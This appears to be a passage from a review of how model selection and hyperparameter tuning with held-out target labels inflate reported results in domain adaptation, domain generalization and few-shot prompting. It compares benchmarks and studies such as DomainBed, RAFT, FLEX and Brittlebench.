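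Entropy was an especially poor selection metric for methods that adapt by lowering entropy, such as TENT. On CIFAR100-C, the TENT settings with the lowest entropy gave 5.3% accuracy, compared with 53.6% without adaptation. Training had lowered entropy whether or not the predictions were right, so low entropy was no longer evidence of accuracy. Consistency worked better for these methods, and SND worked better for methods that train for consistency. Choosing the metric this way usually gave accuracy a few points below the oracle's, but the rule came from comparing results on the target datasets, and it did not hold under more difficult conditions.

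### Learning to choose from other languages

A developer can also train a validator on tasks that do have labels. The label-free selector that Chen and Ritter built for cross-lingual transfer gives each fine-tuned model m a score s(m, l) for language l. A small neural network computes the score from the model's internal representations of unlabelled text in that language, usually together with a numerical description of the language itself. For two models, the estimated probability that the first is better is

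σ( s(m₁, l) − s(m₂, l) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Chen and Ritter trained the network on languages with labelled development sets, where they knew which model was better, and then applied it to a language not used in training. This assumes that the signs of good transfer are the same in the new language.

On average, the selector beat both English selection and selection with 100 labelled target sentences on all five tasks. Its margin over English selection ranged from 0.9 to 3.3 points. In the eight languages new to mBERT, selecting with target labels had improved on English selection by 7.1 points, while the selector improved on it by 4.7. Labels from other languages were therefore a less complete substitute for target labels in the languages that have the fewest labels of their own.

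### Averaging models instead of choosing one

If no score is reliable, a developer can average models instead of choosing one. Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023), in *One For All & All For One*, extended their earlier averaging of checkpoints within a run to runs with different hyperparameters. They fine-tuned XLM-R with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and used the same 21 for every task so that the range would not reflect earlier knowledge of what works. They then randomly selected up to ten runs and averaged the weights of all their checkpoints. They copied the final layer from an initial run and kept it fixed, because the average only makes sense if the runs share that layer.

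| Task | Best of ten runs on English data | Average of ten runs | Best of ten runs on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 77.6 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Question answering | 71.7 | 74.2 | 73.9 |
| Name recognition | 39.9 | 48.4 | 49.9 |

Averaging closed nearly all of the gap between English selection and the oracle on two tasks, and beat the oracle on question answering. More candidates did not help English selection, which scored 41.1 on name recognition with one run and 39.9 with ten, while the averaged model's score rose from 44.6 to 48.4. Averaging only the five checkpoints that did best in English scored 42.8, probably because they often came from the same run and were too similar.

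An average still depends on which models go into it. On question answering, which had only 3,696 training examples, averaging only the last checkpoint of each run scored 74.6, slightly better than averaging all of them. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this to early checkpoints that had not finished learning. The wide searches in domain adaptation produce some models that are no better than guessing, and averaging those in would probably do much more damage. A developer would first have to remove them, which again requires a validator, though it would only need to recognise failed models.

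## Does target selection change which method wins? Evidence from domain adaptation

If selecting models with target labels raised every method's score by the same amount, published scores would be too high but published rankings would still hold. Checking this requires knowing how each paper selected its models, which domain adaptation papers have often omitted or misreported. In 2021, Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers accepted at leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, 35 of which had official code available. Only 11 of those 35 papers named a selection method, and only two of the 11 used the same method in their code.

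| Selection method | Papers that name it | Repositories that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all target labels (full oracle) | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy on some target labels | 3 | 2 |
| Consistency combined with target accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse validation, importance weighting or DEV | 6 | 0 |
| Source accuracy, alone or with the source loss | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy on the target | 0 | 1 |

Of the 35 repositories, 33 used target labels for selection. Eight papers named a method that needs no target labels, but none had matching code. Six of the eight named reverse validation, importance weighting or DEV, while their code used the oracle in five cases and entropy in the sixth. The two papers whose code matched had openly used a labelled subset of the target data. Released code is not always the code that produced the published numbers, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a particular paper misreported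 its method. But with so many mismatches, a reader can't rely on a paper's description of its selection method.

Part of the confusion may arise because researchers choose hyperparameters and checkpoints separately. *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* lists both choices for six published methods. Five of the papers kept the checkpoint with the highest target accuracy. Of these, two reported choosing hyperparameters by importance weighting, though with few details, and three did not say how they chose them. For the sixth method, JUMBOT, researchers kept the last checkpoint but tuned the hyperparameters on target labels. A paper can therefore accurately say that its hyperparameters were tuned without target labels, even if those labels were used to choose the checkpoint.

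The practice extended beyond photographs to laser scans of streets. In *SALUDA*, Michele, Boulch and colleagues (2023) adapt a model from one type of laser sensor to another. They describe tuning on a labelled target validation set as common practice, call it closer to semi-supervision, and choose their own method's settings with label-free validators.

### A lead that shrank in a rerun

New adaptation methods appeared to be improving quickly. For each year and each Office-Home task, Musgrave and colleagues averaged the published leads of the best method over DANN. The largest average rose from 4.0 points in 2017 to 20.3 in 2021. When they ran the algorithms from 20 papers themselves, with 100 random settings for each algorithm on each task, the largest lead over DANN was 7.9 points. On Office-31, the largest lead was 5.6 points, compared with 15.7 in the papers.

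The two Office-Home figures come from different tasks. The published lead of 20.3 points was for adapting from product images to art, and on that task the best method in the rerun beat DANN by only 3.5 points. The lead of 7.9 points was for adapting from clip art to product images.

Withholding target labels did not cause the drop, because the rerun also selected every model with the oracle. Several other things had changed:

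- The training sets were 20% smaller, because Musgrave and colleagues set some images aside for testing.
- They scored models on target images that had not been used in training, while papers usually score the same unlabelled images that the model adapted to.
- They gave every class equal weight in the accuracy.
- They implemented and tuned all the methods in the same way. Papers seldom rerun their baselines, so DANN may have been tested only a few times over the years.

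Changing the scoring had a small effect. Among methods that beat the unadapted model on Office-Home, average accuracy was 67.9% with the papers' scoring and 66.5% with the new scoring. Better tuning of DANN probably explains more, but not everything, since the largest lead over the unadapted model also fell, from 32.5 points to 12.7. The unadapted model has no adaptation settings to tune, so the rerun probably also started from a stronger network. Musgrave and colleagues did not measure how much each change contributed.

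The rerun also changed the ranking. Even with oracle selection, seven methods averaged below the unadapted model's 62.6% on Office-Home. An old method that trains the model to make confident predictions on the target averaged 66.7% and beat several more complicated methods.

Replacing the oracle with a validator could change the order again. The leading method falls behind if it loses more points than its lead and the other method's loss combined. With oracle selection, GVB, a more recent adversarial method, led DANN by 2.0 points on Office-Home and trailed it by 0.2 on Office-31. When the validator DEV chose the settings and checkpoints, GVB lost an average of 16.0 points across 11 tasks and DANN lost 5.5. A user who relied on DEV would probably have done better with DANN, although the losses varied a lot between tasks.

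### Seven ways of choosing among partial adaptation methods

A more direct test is to rank the same methods under several selection rules. *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* does this for partial adaptation, in which the target contains only some of the source's classes and the user doesn't know which. It compares six adaptation methods and an unadapted model, all with the same network design, under seven rules for choosing both the hyperparameters and the checkpoint. Four rules use no target labels, and the other three use one label per class, 100 random labels or all the labels. The table shows the best method under each rule, with its average accuracy in percent.

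| Selection rule | Best on partial Office-Home | Best on partial VisDA |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | BA3US, 68.3 | MPOT, 70.0 |
| Entropy | JUMBOT, 74.6 | MPOT, 74.6 |
| DEV | AR, 64.3 | AR, 67.2 |
| SND | BA3US, 75.4 | MPOT, 78.4 |
| One label per class | JUMBOT, 75.0 | JUMBOT, 78.3 |
| 100 random labels | JUMBOT, 75.7 | MPOT, 86.7 |
| All target labels | MPOT, 77.3 | MPOT, 87.0 |

On Office-Home, four methods each came first under at least one selection rule. MPOT, which matches part of the source data to the target, was the most accurate when selection used all the target labels. When selection used SND instead, MPOT was the worst of the seven models at 46.9%, below the unadapted model's 59.6%. Someone who chose MPOT from the oracle results and then tuned it with SND would have ended up with a less accurate model than one with no adaptation. The ranking was more stable on VisDA,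 where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real, and MPOT came first under five of the seven rules.

Some of these changes are too small to matter. MPOT led JUMBOT by only 0.2 points on Office-Home with all the labels, and accuracy on VisDA often varied by several points between random seeds. But MPOT's 30-point fall on Office-Home is far larger than that variation.

With 100 random labels, accuracy was within 1.6 points of the oracle's in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset. One of the exceptions was MPOT on Office-Home, which lost 4.3 points and dropped out of first place. One label per class (25 labels on Office-Home and 6 on VisDA) was much less reliable. For SAFN on Office-Home, it gave 49.3% accuracy, lower than any of the label-free rules.

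A user with 100 target labels might prefer to train on them rather than use them only for model selection. The study notes that in partial adaptation the user does not know how many classes are present. Office-Home has 65 possible classes, so 100 labels could average fewer than two per class, which makes them hard to divide between training and validation. The study does not test training on these labels, so it can't show whether training or selection is the better use.

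Hyperparameters may also carry target information from one task to another. To save computation, the researchers tuned each method on one Office-Home task and used the same settings for the other 11, since an earlier study had found that settings carried over well. The researchers conjecture that the settings may implicitly encode how many source classes are missing from the target. This is plausible because all 12 tasks keep the same 25 classes. Settings tuned with labels on one task could then help on the others by fitting that shared class count, which a real user would not know.

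### Two versions of DomainBed

The same question arises in domain generalization, where training uses no target data. DomainBed, the testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for it, compares algorithms on seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains, and each domain in turn serves as the target while the algorithm trains on the others. For every algorithm and target, DomainBed draws 20 random hyperparameter settings and picks one of the resulting models by each of three rules:

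- accuracy on held-out images from the training domains;
- average accuracy when each training domain in turn is left out of training;
- accuracy on held-out images from the target (the 20-query oracle).

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their error bars include random variation from the hyperparameter search. They used separate images for selection and evaluation.

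The first version, in July 2020, covered nine algorithms, including invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2021 covered 14 algorithms and reran the experiments. The table compares ordinary training with IRM in both versions, in percent. The last two columns average the six datasets other than Colored MNIST.

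| Version and selection rule | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | All seven, ordinary | All seven, IRM | Other six, ordinary | Other six, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| 2020, one domain left out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| 2020, oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |
| 2021, training domains | 51.5 | 52.0 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 67.6 |
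| 2021, one domain left out | 36.7 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 65.6 |
| 2021, oracle | 57.8 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 70.5 | 66.7 |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's first version, IRM scored a point below ordinary training overall with selection on the training domains, but 0.3 points above it with oracle selection. The reversal came entirely from Colored MNIST, where the oracle raised IRM's score by 18.4 points and ordinary training's by 6.5. On the other six datasets, ordinary training was ahead under all three selection rules.

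The overall reversal disappeared in the final version. Oracle selection still raised IRM's score on Colored MNIST by 15.7 points, compared with 6.3 for ordinary training, but IRM did worse elsewhere. Its oracle score on DomainNet, the largest dataset, fell from 36.0% in the first version to 28.0%. The new score had a standard error of 5.1 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

The selection rule hardly changed which algorithms led in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's final version. CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of features similar across domains, had the highest average under all three rules. The same five algorithms, including ordinary training, were the top five under both training-domain selection and the oracle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point under any rule. The one exception in their table is CORAL, which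 led by 1.8 points when selection left out one domain at a time. None of the improvements over ordinary training was statistically significant.

The search range for hyperparameters may matter more than the selection rule. MMD, another method that aligns features across domains, had the best oracle average in the first version, at 69.4%, but tied for last in the final version, at 66.9%. The main cause was DomainNet, where its score fell from 39.8% to 23.5%. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later ran MMD and found that its training loss did not go down until they lowered the range for one hyperparameter. MMD then scored 39.3% on DomainNet, even with a different pre-trained network that gave ordinary training a slightly lower score. Because the problem showed in the training loss, they could notice it without target labels.

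### Why Colored MNIST is different

In most of DomainBed's datasets, changing the domain alters how the images look but probably not their correct labels. For example, a dog is labelled "dog" in both photos and cartoons. A model that recognises dogs well in held-out photos and paintings will therefore tend to recognise them well in cartoons too, so selecting on the training domains and selecting on the target tend to pick similar models.

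In Colored MNIST, each digit belongs to one of two classes, and its colour is a good clue to the class in some domains but misleading in another, much like the low frequency in the two-frequency experiment. Selection on the training domains therefore favours models that rely on colour, while the oracle can pick one that ignores it. Ordinary training seldom produces models that ignore colour, but IRM does under some settings because it penalises features whose relation to the label varies between domains. VREx, which did best with the oracle in the two-frequency experiment, gained 15.2 points from oracle selection on Colored MNIST in the final version of DomainBed.

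The oracle's ranking on Colored MNIST is therefore correct in one sense, since IRM did train better models than ordinary training. But without target labels, a user could not have identified those models and would have got about 52% accuracy from either method, compared with about 50% from guessing.

On natural images, the oracle again made little difference to ordinary training in the final version, except on the wildlife photos in Terra Incognita. There it raised ordinary training by 6.9 points and IRM by 2.9, which put ordinary training ahead. The same switch occurred in the first version. But IRM's lead without the oracle was only about a point, and results on this dataset fluctuate so much that Yu and colleagues left it out of their rankings.

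The oracle is thus most likely to have a large effect when a clue that works in the training data is misleading in the target. This can happen with real data, for example when a hospital's scanning routine is related to its patients' illnesses. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, built such cases from intensive-care records. In one, they gave the model a copy of the correct label with some errors added. In the version most likely to mislead the model, the copy was wrong for about 10% of patients on average in the training domains but for 90% in the target.

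Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues selected models without using the target. They compared selection on the training domains with selection on a separate validation domain, where the copied label was wrong half the time and therefore useless. A model that depends on the copy does badly there, so selection can reject it without target labels. This approach requires labels from another hospital that resembles the target more than the training hospitals do, and a user may not know which hospital that is. On real chest X-rays, none of the seven alternatives they tested consistently beat ordinary training. On the altered records, some methods did slightly better, but only when the misleading clue was strong.

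### One choice for several test domains

DomainBed lets researchers choose new hyperparameters for every target domain. Yu and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because the aim is a model that works in many unseen domains, and that it gives target labels many opportunities to influence the results. Even a researcher who selects on the training domains could first use target results to narrow the range of hyperparameters. Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several target domains at once, so that one choice of hyperparameters has to suit them all.

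Choosing one setting for several domains should help because it limits how much information the choices can convey about the target labels. If researchers choose among 20 settings separately for each of DomainNet's six domains, the choices can convey up to 26 bits. If they group the domains into three pairs and make one choice per pair, the limit is 13 bits. The best setting for one domain may also be a poor one for another, which reduces the gain from selection.

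Yu and colleagues measured the effect by dividing the domains of two datasets into groups of three, training on one group and testing on the other. They compared the oracle's choice with the choice made on the training domains. The table gives the oracle's advantage in percentage points when it had to choose a single setting for one, two or three target domains. NICO++ is a collection of photos sorted by background or context.

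| Target domains | One at a time | Two together | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Testing on three domains together removed 35% to 79% of the advantage. But the advantage was small to begin with, at most 1.26 points, and the experiment did not include a dataset like Colored MNIST, where target labels help most. Testing on several domains also does little to reduce the advantage if the domains share the property that the labels reveal. In the partial adaptation study, all 12 Office-Home tasks had the same 25 classes, so settings that suited the number of missing classes would have worked for every task.

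Yu and colleagues also published new rankings of ten algorithms, in which some moved by as many as five places. Hidden target selection may not explain these changes, because Yu and colleagues also tried fewer hyperparameter settings and replaced a network pre-trained on labelled ImageNet photos with one pre-trained without labels. They consider the ImageNet labels another source of information about the test domains. SWAD, which averages weights from the course of training, came first in both rankings.

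### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers are often more open about selection, but they still disagree about what is acceptable. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) calls model selection an unresolved issue in domain adaptation. It adapts to unlabelled tissue images and uses a separate validation set to choose the learning rate, the number of epochs and other settings. It cites as precedent researchers who labelled 300 target samples by hand for this purpose. The paper does at least disclose the validation set, so readers can take it into account.

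*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how attractive people find an image, uses no target validation set. For DANN, it sets the training schedule so that the domain classifier is right about half the time, which means it can no longer tell the domains apart. This rule needs no labels, but *XPASS-Vis* builds two other methods on the DeepCORAL weights that performed best on a related task in the benchmark. If "best" refers to measured performance on the target domain, labels may have influenced the results.

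A comparison is also convincing when only the competitors get target labels and the new method still wins. In *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, the new method chooses its model by the nuclear norm, a label-free score that is high when predictions are confident and varied. It still did better, by an average of 12.4% in one comparison with the strongest competitor. The competitors' use of target labels for selection can't explain this lead, although other differences between the experiments might.

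The clearest recent evidence about rankings comes from *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, which tests ten algorithms and 13 validators on 11 medical tasks. On the task using two phases of the ADNI study, AD2A, an algorithm designed for brain scans, ranked first among nine algorithms under oracle selection. It stayed first with only two of the eight validators for which the paper gives detailed results. DANN and ATDOC each came first with two of the others, and DALN and MMD with one each.

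Many of these differences are within the variation between repeated runs, so a new winner doesn't always mean the methods' true order has changed. With DEV, for example, DANN beat DALN by half a point, but both varied by at least six points between runs. However, MMD was the best of the nine methods with SND, at 84.2%, and the worst with ClassAMI, at 58.1%.

The choice of validator can also decide whether adaptation appears to work. Seven of the nine algorithms beat a model trained only on source data with the oracle, compared with five with information maximization. Across all 11 tasks, label-free selection fell short of the oracle by an average of 6.4 points, even though the researchers had used target labels to identify the best validator for each task. One of their proposed remedies combines the predictions of the checkpoints that a validator selects from each algorithm, which removes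 the need to choose a single algorithm. This narrows the gap to the oracle but does not close it.

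## How much few-shot ability came from held-out labels? Evidence from language models

A language model can attempt a new task from a few worked examples, but its accuracy depends heavily on the wording around them. The developers of GPT-3 and similar models chose that wording using other labelled examples. Perez and colleagues measured how much accuracy remains when the worked examples are the only labels available for choosing a prompt.

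Perez and colleagues used LAMA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can recall facts such as Dante's birthplace. The facts fall into 41 relations, such as "born in", and each relation counts as a separate task. Each task had up to 16 candidate prompts, with an average of 12. Researchers had written some by hand and produced others by automatic paraphrase or by extracting phrases from Wikipedia. Perez and colleagues tested nine models, from a compressed version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and gave each model five worked examples.

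### Two ways to choose a prompt with five labels

Cross-validation hides one worked example at a time, puts the other four in the prompt, and records the probability the model gives the hidden answer. Minimum description length (MDL) takes the examples in order and tests the model on each one with only the earlier examples in the prompt. The name comes from data compression, where a model that predicts the answers well can be used to store them in fewer bits. Both criteria average −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, and pick the prompt with the lowest average. Counting correct answers instead would leave many prompts tied, since there are only five examples.

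Suppose there are three worked examples and two candidate prompts, A and B, and the model gives the correct answers these probabilities:

| Fact to predict | Cross-validation, A | Cross-validation, B | MDL, A | MDL, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante: Florence | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Mozart: Salzburg | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Curie: Warsaw | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average of −ln p | 1.07 | 0.92 | 1.24 | 1.71 |

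Cross-validation picks B, but MDL picks A because B does badly before the prompt contains any examples. The cross-validation choice depends on a single fact. If the model had given Warsaw a probability of 0.4 with prompt A, A's average would have been 0.84 and A would have won. Perez and colleagues removed one source of noise by averaging over all 120 orders of the five examples, but they could not remove the noise from which five facts they had drawn.

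### What the held-out labels added

Prompts chosen by either criterion scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the prompt that did best on held-out examples. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt about 56% of the time, little better than chance. About 27% of the time, selection lowered accuracy by around 13%. With the largest GPT-3, one choice in 20 lowered it by 40%.

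A small model with the best prompt often outperformed a larger model whose prompt had been selected with five labels. Published comparisons between models could therefore reflect how many labels each developer used to select prompts, as well as how good the models were.

Perez and colleagues tried up to 40 examples with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and found that more labels did not consistently improve selection. Using more computation or favoring prompts with stable results didn't help either. Selection was just as erratic on three classification tasks with only three or four candidate prompts. In test-time adaptation, 100 labels had usually been enough to choose good settings, so 40 may be too few.

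The gap of 5 to 7 points probably overstates how much held-out labels helped. Perez and colleagues appear to have chosen the best prompt and measured its accuracy on the same examples, with only 120 per relation. If 12 prompts all had a true accuracy of 30% and made independent errors, the highest score would exceed 30% by nearly 7 points on average. Real prompts differ in accuracy and tend to fail on the same facts, so luck probably explains much less than that. The comparison with the average prompt is more reliable because neither criterion used the test examples. It shows that five labels helped little in choosing a prompt.

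### ADAPET without its validation labels

Perez and colleagues found the same problem with hyperparameters. At the time, ADAPET was the best few-shot method on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. ADAPET fine-tunes a language model on 32 labelled examples per task, but its developers had used validation labels to choose the prompt, the checkpoint and the fraction of words hidden from the model during training.

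Perez and colleagues used the first prompt on the list for every task. They chose among 16 combinations of four stopping points and four fractions of hidden words by cross-validation or MDL. They repeated the experiment with four different sets of 32 examples.

| How the settings were chosen | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 16 on validation labels | 69.4 |
| Average of all 16 | 73.9 |
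| MDL on the 32 examples | 73.4 |
| Cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |
| Best of 16 on validation labels | 77.2 |

Both criteria did slightly worse than a random choice would on average. Choosing among 16 combinations conveys at most four bits per task, yet choosing with validation labels raised the score by about four points over either criterion. Some of this increase may again be luck, since the same validation set seems to have been used for both choosing and scoring.

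Without those labels, ADAPET fell behind two earlier methods, PET (74.1) and its iterative version, iPET (76.8). Perez and colleagues conclude that validation labels can give a false appearance of progress. But they took the PET and iPET scores from earlier work without retuning the methods, and they doubt that anyone could have designed such complex methods without looking at validation results. The experiment therefore shows how much ADAPET depended on validation labels, but not which of the three methods is best under the same conditions.

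### Using every prompt instead of choosing one

Schick and Schütze accept that a few labels can't reliably identify the best prompt, but argue that a well-built method doesn't need to. Their method, PET, uses prompts that add a blank to a text, such as "It was ___" after a film review. It trains a separate model for each prompt to fill the blank with a word that stands for the correct class. These models together label a collection of unlabelled texts, and a final classifier learns from the newly labelled texts.

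Schick and Schütze wrote 23 prompts for each of three text-classification datasets and trained on 10 or 100 labelled examples, plus 1,000 unlabelled ones. PET consistently beat even the best single prompt, which a user could not have identified without held-out labels. When they started with three good prompts and added others made of random words, accuracy hardly changed, even when the random prompts made up more than half of the total. Four good prompts worked nearly as well as 23.

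Part of PET's advantage came from the unlabelled texts, which the single-prompt models did not use. Even with one prompt, PET was much more accurate than the average single-prompt model. But users without unlabelled texts can generate them. When Schick and Schütze replaced the real texts with ones written by GPT-2, PET's accuracy stayed within a point of its original level.

These results are compatible with those of Perez and colleagues, because PET combines prompts instead of choosing one, much as averaging checkpoints avoided choosing a checkpoint in cross-lingual transfer. PET does not help users who must send a single prompt to a model whose weights they cannot train.

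### Benchmarks that withhold labels or fix the rules

Schick and Schütze tested PET on RAFT because the benchmark's design makes it hard to tune on held-out labels. In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that people would pay to have done, such as sorting bank customers' questions and screening papers for a review. Each task comes with written instructions, 50 labelled examples drawn at random, and between 150 and 5,000 unlabelled test examples. Developers may train on the unlabelled examples and on other datasets. They upload predictions, which the organisers score once a week to limit what developers can learn from repeated attempts.

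Alex and colleagues tuned their GPT-3 baseline under these rules by leave-one-out cross-validation on the labelled examples. Task-specific instructions scored 4 points higher than generic ones, and worked examples similar to the text being classified scored 3 points higher than random ones. Both gains were averaged over all 11 tasks, so the choices were based on far more labels than a user with one task would have.

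Without worked examples, GPT-3's macro-averaged F1 fell from 62.7 to 29.2, which is below the 33.1 obtained by always giving the most common answer. Few-shot ability was therefore substantial even without a large validation set, though a better zero-shot prompt might have narrowed the difference.

PET's average was higher, but the results differed widely between tasks. On the bank questions, PET scored 59.3 and GPT-3 scored 29.9, while the crowd workers used as the human comparison scored 60.7. On detecting hate speech, PET scored 48.3, below GPT-3's 52.6 and far below the workers' 72.2.

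RAFT's protection is incomplete. The test labels for nine of the 11 tasks are publicly available, although Alex and colleagues discourage developers from looking for them. Each task also has only one set of 50 training examples, so a method could do well because that set happens to suit it.

*FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) deals with this kind of luck by repeating the test. The benchmark covers 20 datasets and tests each method on 90 separate few-shot problems per dataset, with one to five labelled examples per class. In simulations, confidence intervals became reliable only with more than 60 problems, while several earlier evaluations had used 1, 5 or 10. FLEX provides no validation labels or unlabelled data for the test tasks, and developers choose one set of hyperparameters on other tasks and use it throughout.

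Bragg and colleagues also built UniFew, a simple method for these rules. It turns every task into a multiple-choice question, using only four prompt templates for all 20 datasets, and trains for a fixed 400 steps. Its average accuracy was 56.5% with no examples and 69.3% with a few. With additional training on labelled examples from other tasks, these rose to 71.0% and 77.9%. A few labels still added 7 to 13 points with no tuning on the individual test tasks. Neither benchmark measures how much higher the same methods would score with held-out labels, so their results can't confirm the size of the gap that Perez and colleagues found.

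### CLIP's prompts and the adapters built on it

In vision-language models, the prompt takes the place of a trained classifier. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors and assigns each image to the class whose description has the closest vector. Its developers reported that putting "a photo of a" before each class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the names alone. Averaging the vectors from 80 phrases added another 3.5 points.

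The developers also adapted the wording to each dataset. Hugging Face's *Prompts for Image Classification*, a copy of their prompt file, has separate class names and templates for 26 datasets. For a dataset of facial expressions, it lists several names for some emotions. Much of this wording could come from ordinary knowledge of what the images show.

OpenAI's public announcement, *CLIP*, presents the model as working on benchmarks "without directly optimizing" for them. That is accurate for the weights, but the developers tuned the ImageNet prompts on labelled images. The file doesn't show which of the other prompts depended on labels, and the effect on their scores is unknown.

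Later researchers added adapters to CLIP. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on a few labelled images per class while the rest of the model stays fixed. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers apparently tuned several of these adapters on the test set or on a large validation set.

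To see how much this mattered, they found the best adapter settings for each of 11 datasets using all its test labels, then used those settings on the other datasets. They compared the adapters with a linear probe, a simple classifier that starts from CLIP's text vectors and needs no tuning for individual datasets. With settings from another dataset, the adapters did up to 21% worse than the probe. The adapters needed settings tuned on the target dataset to beat it.

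In a further test, each method kept its settings fixed across all 11 datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent for one version of CLIP. CLAP, the method Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues propose, keeps the classifier close to the text vectors and sets the strength of this constraint using only the training images.

| Method | 1 image per class | 4 images per class | 16 images per class |
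|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with prompts only | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| TIP-Adapter | 58.9 | 61.5 | 64.6 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 58.4 | 66.2 | 73.4 |
| TaskRes, enhanced version | 61.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 |
| Linear probe | 61.3 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
| CLAP | 62.8 | 69.1 | 74.6 |

All the methods still learned from the labelled images, so few-shot improvement did not depend on hidden labels. However, the more complicated adapters lost most of their advantage over the probe.

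Even this stricter test was not entirely free of target labels. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues reused the dataset-specific prompts from earlier papers, and they simplified CLAP after their own experiments showed that a fuller version might overfit. But they had to use one configuration for all 11 datasets, which limits how closely it could fit any one of them.

They also compared methods using the same number of labels. With four images per class for training and four for validation, the best earlier method scored 70.8%. The linear probe and CLAP, both trained on all eight, scored 71.4% and 72.1%. With 16 for training and four for validation, an earlier method that fine-tunes part of CLIP scored 77.1%, compared with 75.1% for CLAP trained on all 20. Holding labels back for selection was a poor use of them when there were few, but may be worthwhile when there are more. The methods differ in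 other ways, so the split alone may not explain the result.

### How far prompts still move scores

Prompt wording greatly affected the scores of some older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst prompt scored 9.4%. More recent models' scores vary less on average, but wording still affects them.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. They introduced typos, added stray characters or irrelevant context, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. A single alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. The table gives changes in percentage points from the original wording, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the published losses and ranges.

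| Model | Loss from the worst typos or spacing | Loss from the worst paraphrase | Gain from the best paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 7.1 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

A developer has reason to choose a different prompt only if it improves on the standard wording, and the improvements were small. For the two commercial models, the best variant of any one kind added at most 1.5 points. The losses matter more when comparing models, because a developer who tests a competitor's model with an unsuitable prompt could understate its accuracy by several points. Romanou and colleagues designed the variants to test robustness, so a search for better prompts might find larger gains.

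Greater size only partly protects a model against rewording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were more robust to it. In *Brittlebench*, the larger Llama 3.1 lost about half as much performance as the smaller one on average, but GPT-5 lost more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

Reasoning at length before answering may help more. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three very different prompts. These were a plain request for the answer, instructions to follow an expert's method, and an instruction to reply with only a single letter. No model's accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, although scores this close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to help. But two small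 models that scored around 57% and 63% also varied by at most 1.5 points.

Results could differ on other kinds of task. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested 58 prompts on six models that graded the quality of research, and found that the choice of model usually mattered more than the prompt. Prompts can matter a great deal for models that interpret images, as the 24-point differences between templates for CT scans showed.

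Ku's results also show that a small test set can make one prompt look better than another. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53.2% with the simple prompt and 70.1% with the single-letter prompt. On the larger set, it scored 63.2% and 62.7%, respectively. A developer who chose the single-letter prompt on the short test and reported that score would have overstated the model's accuracy by about seven points.

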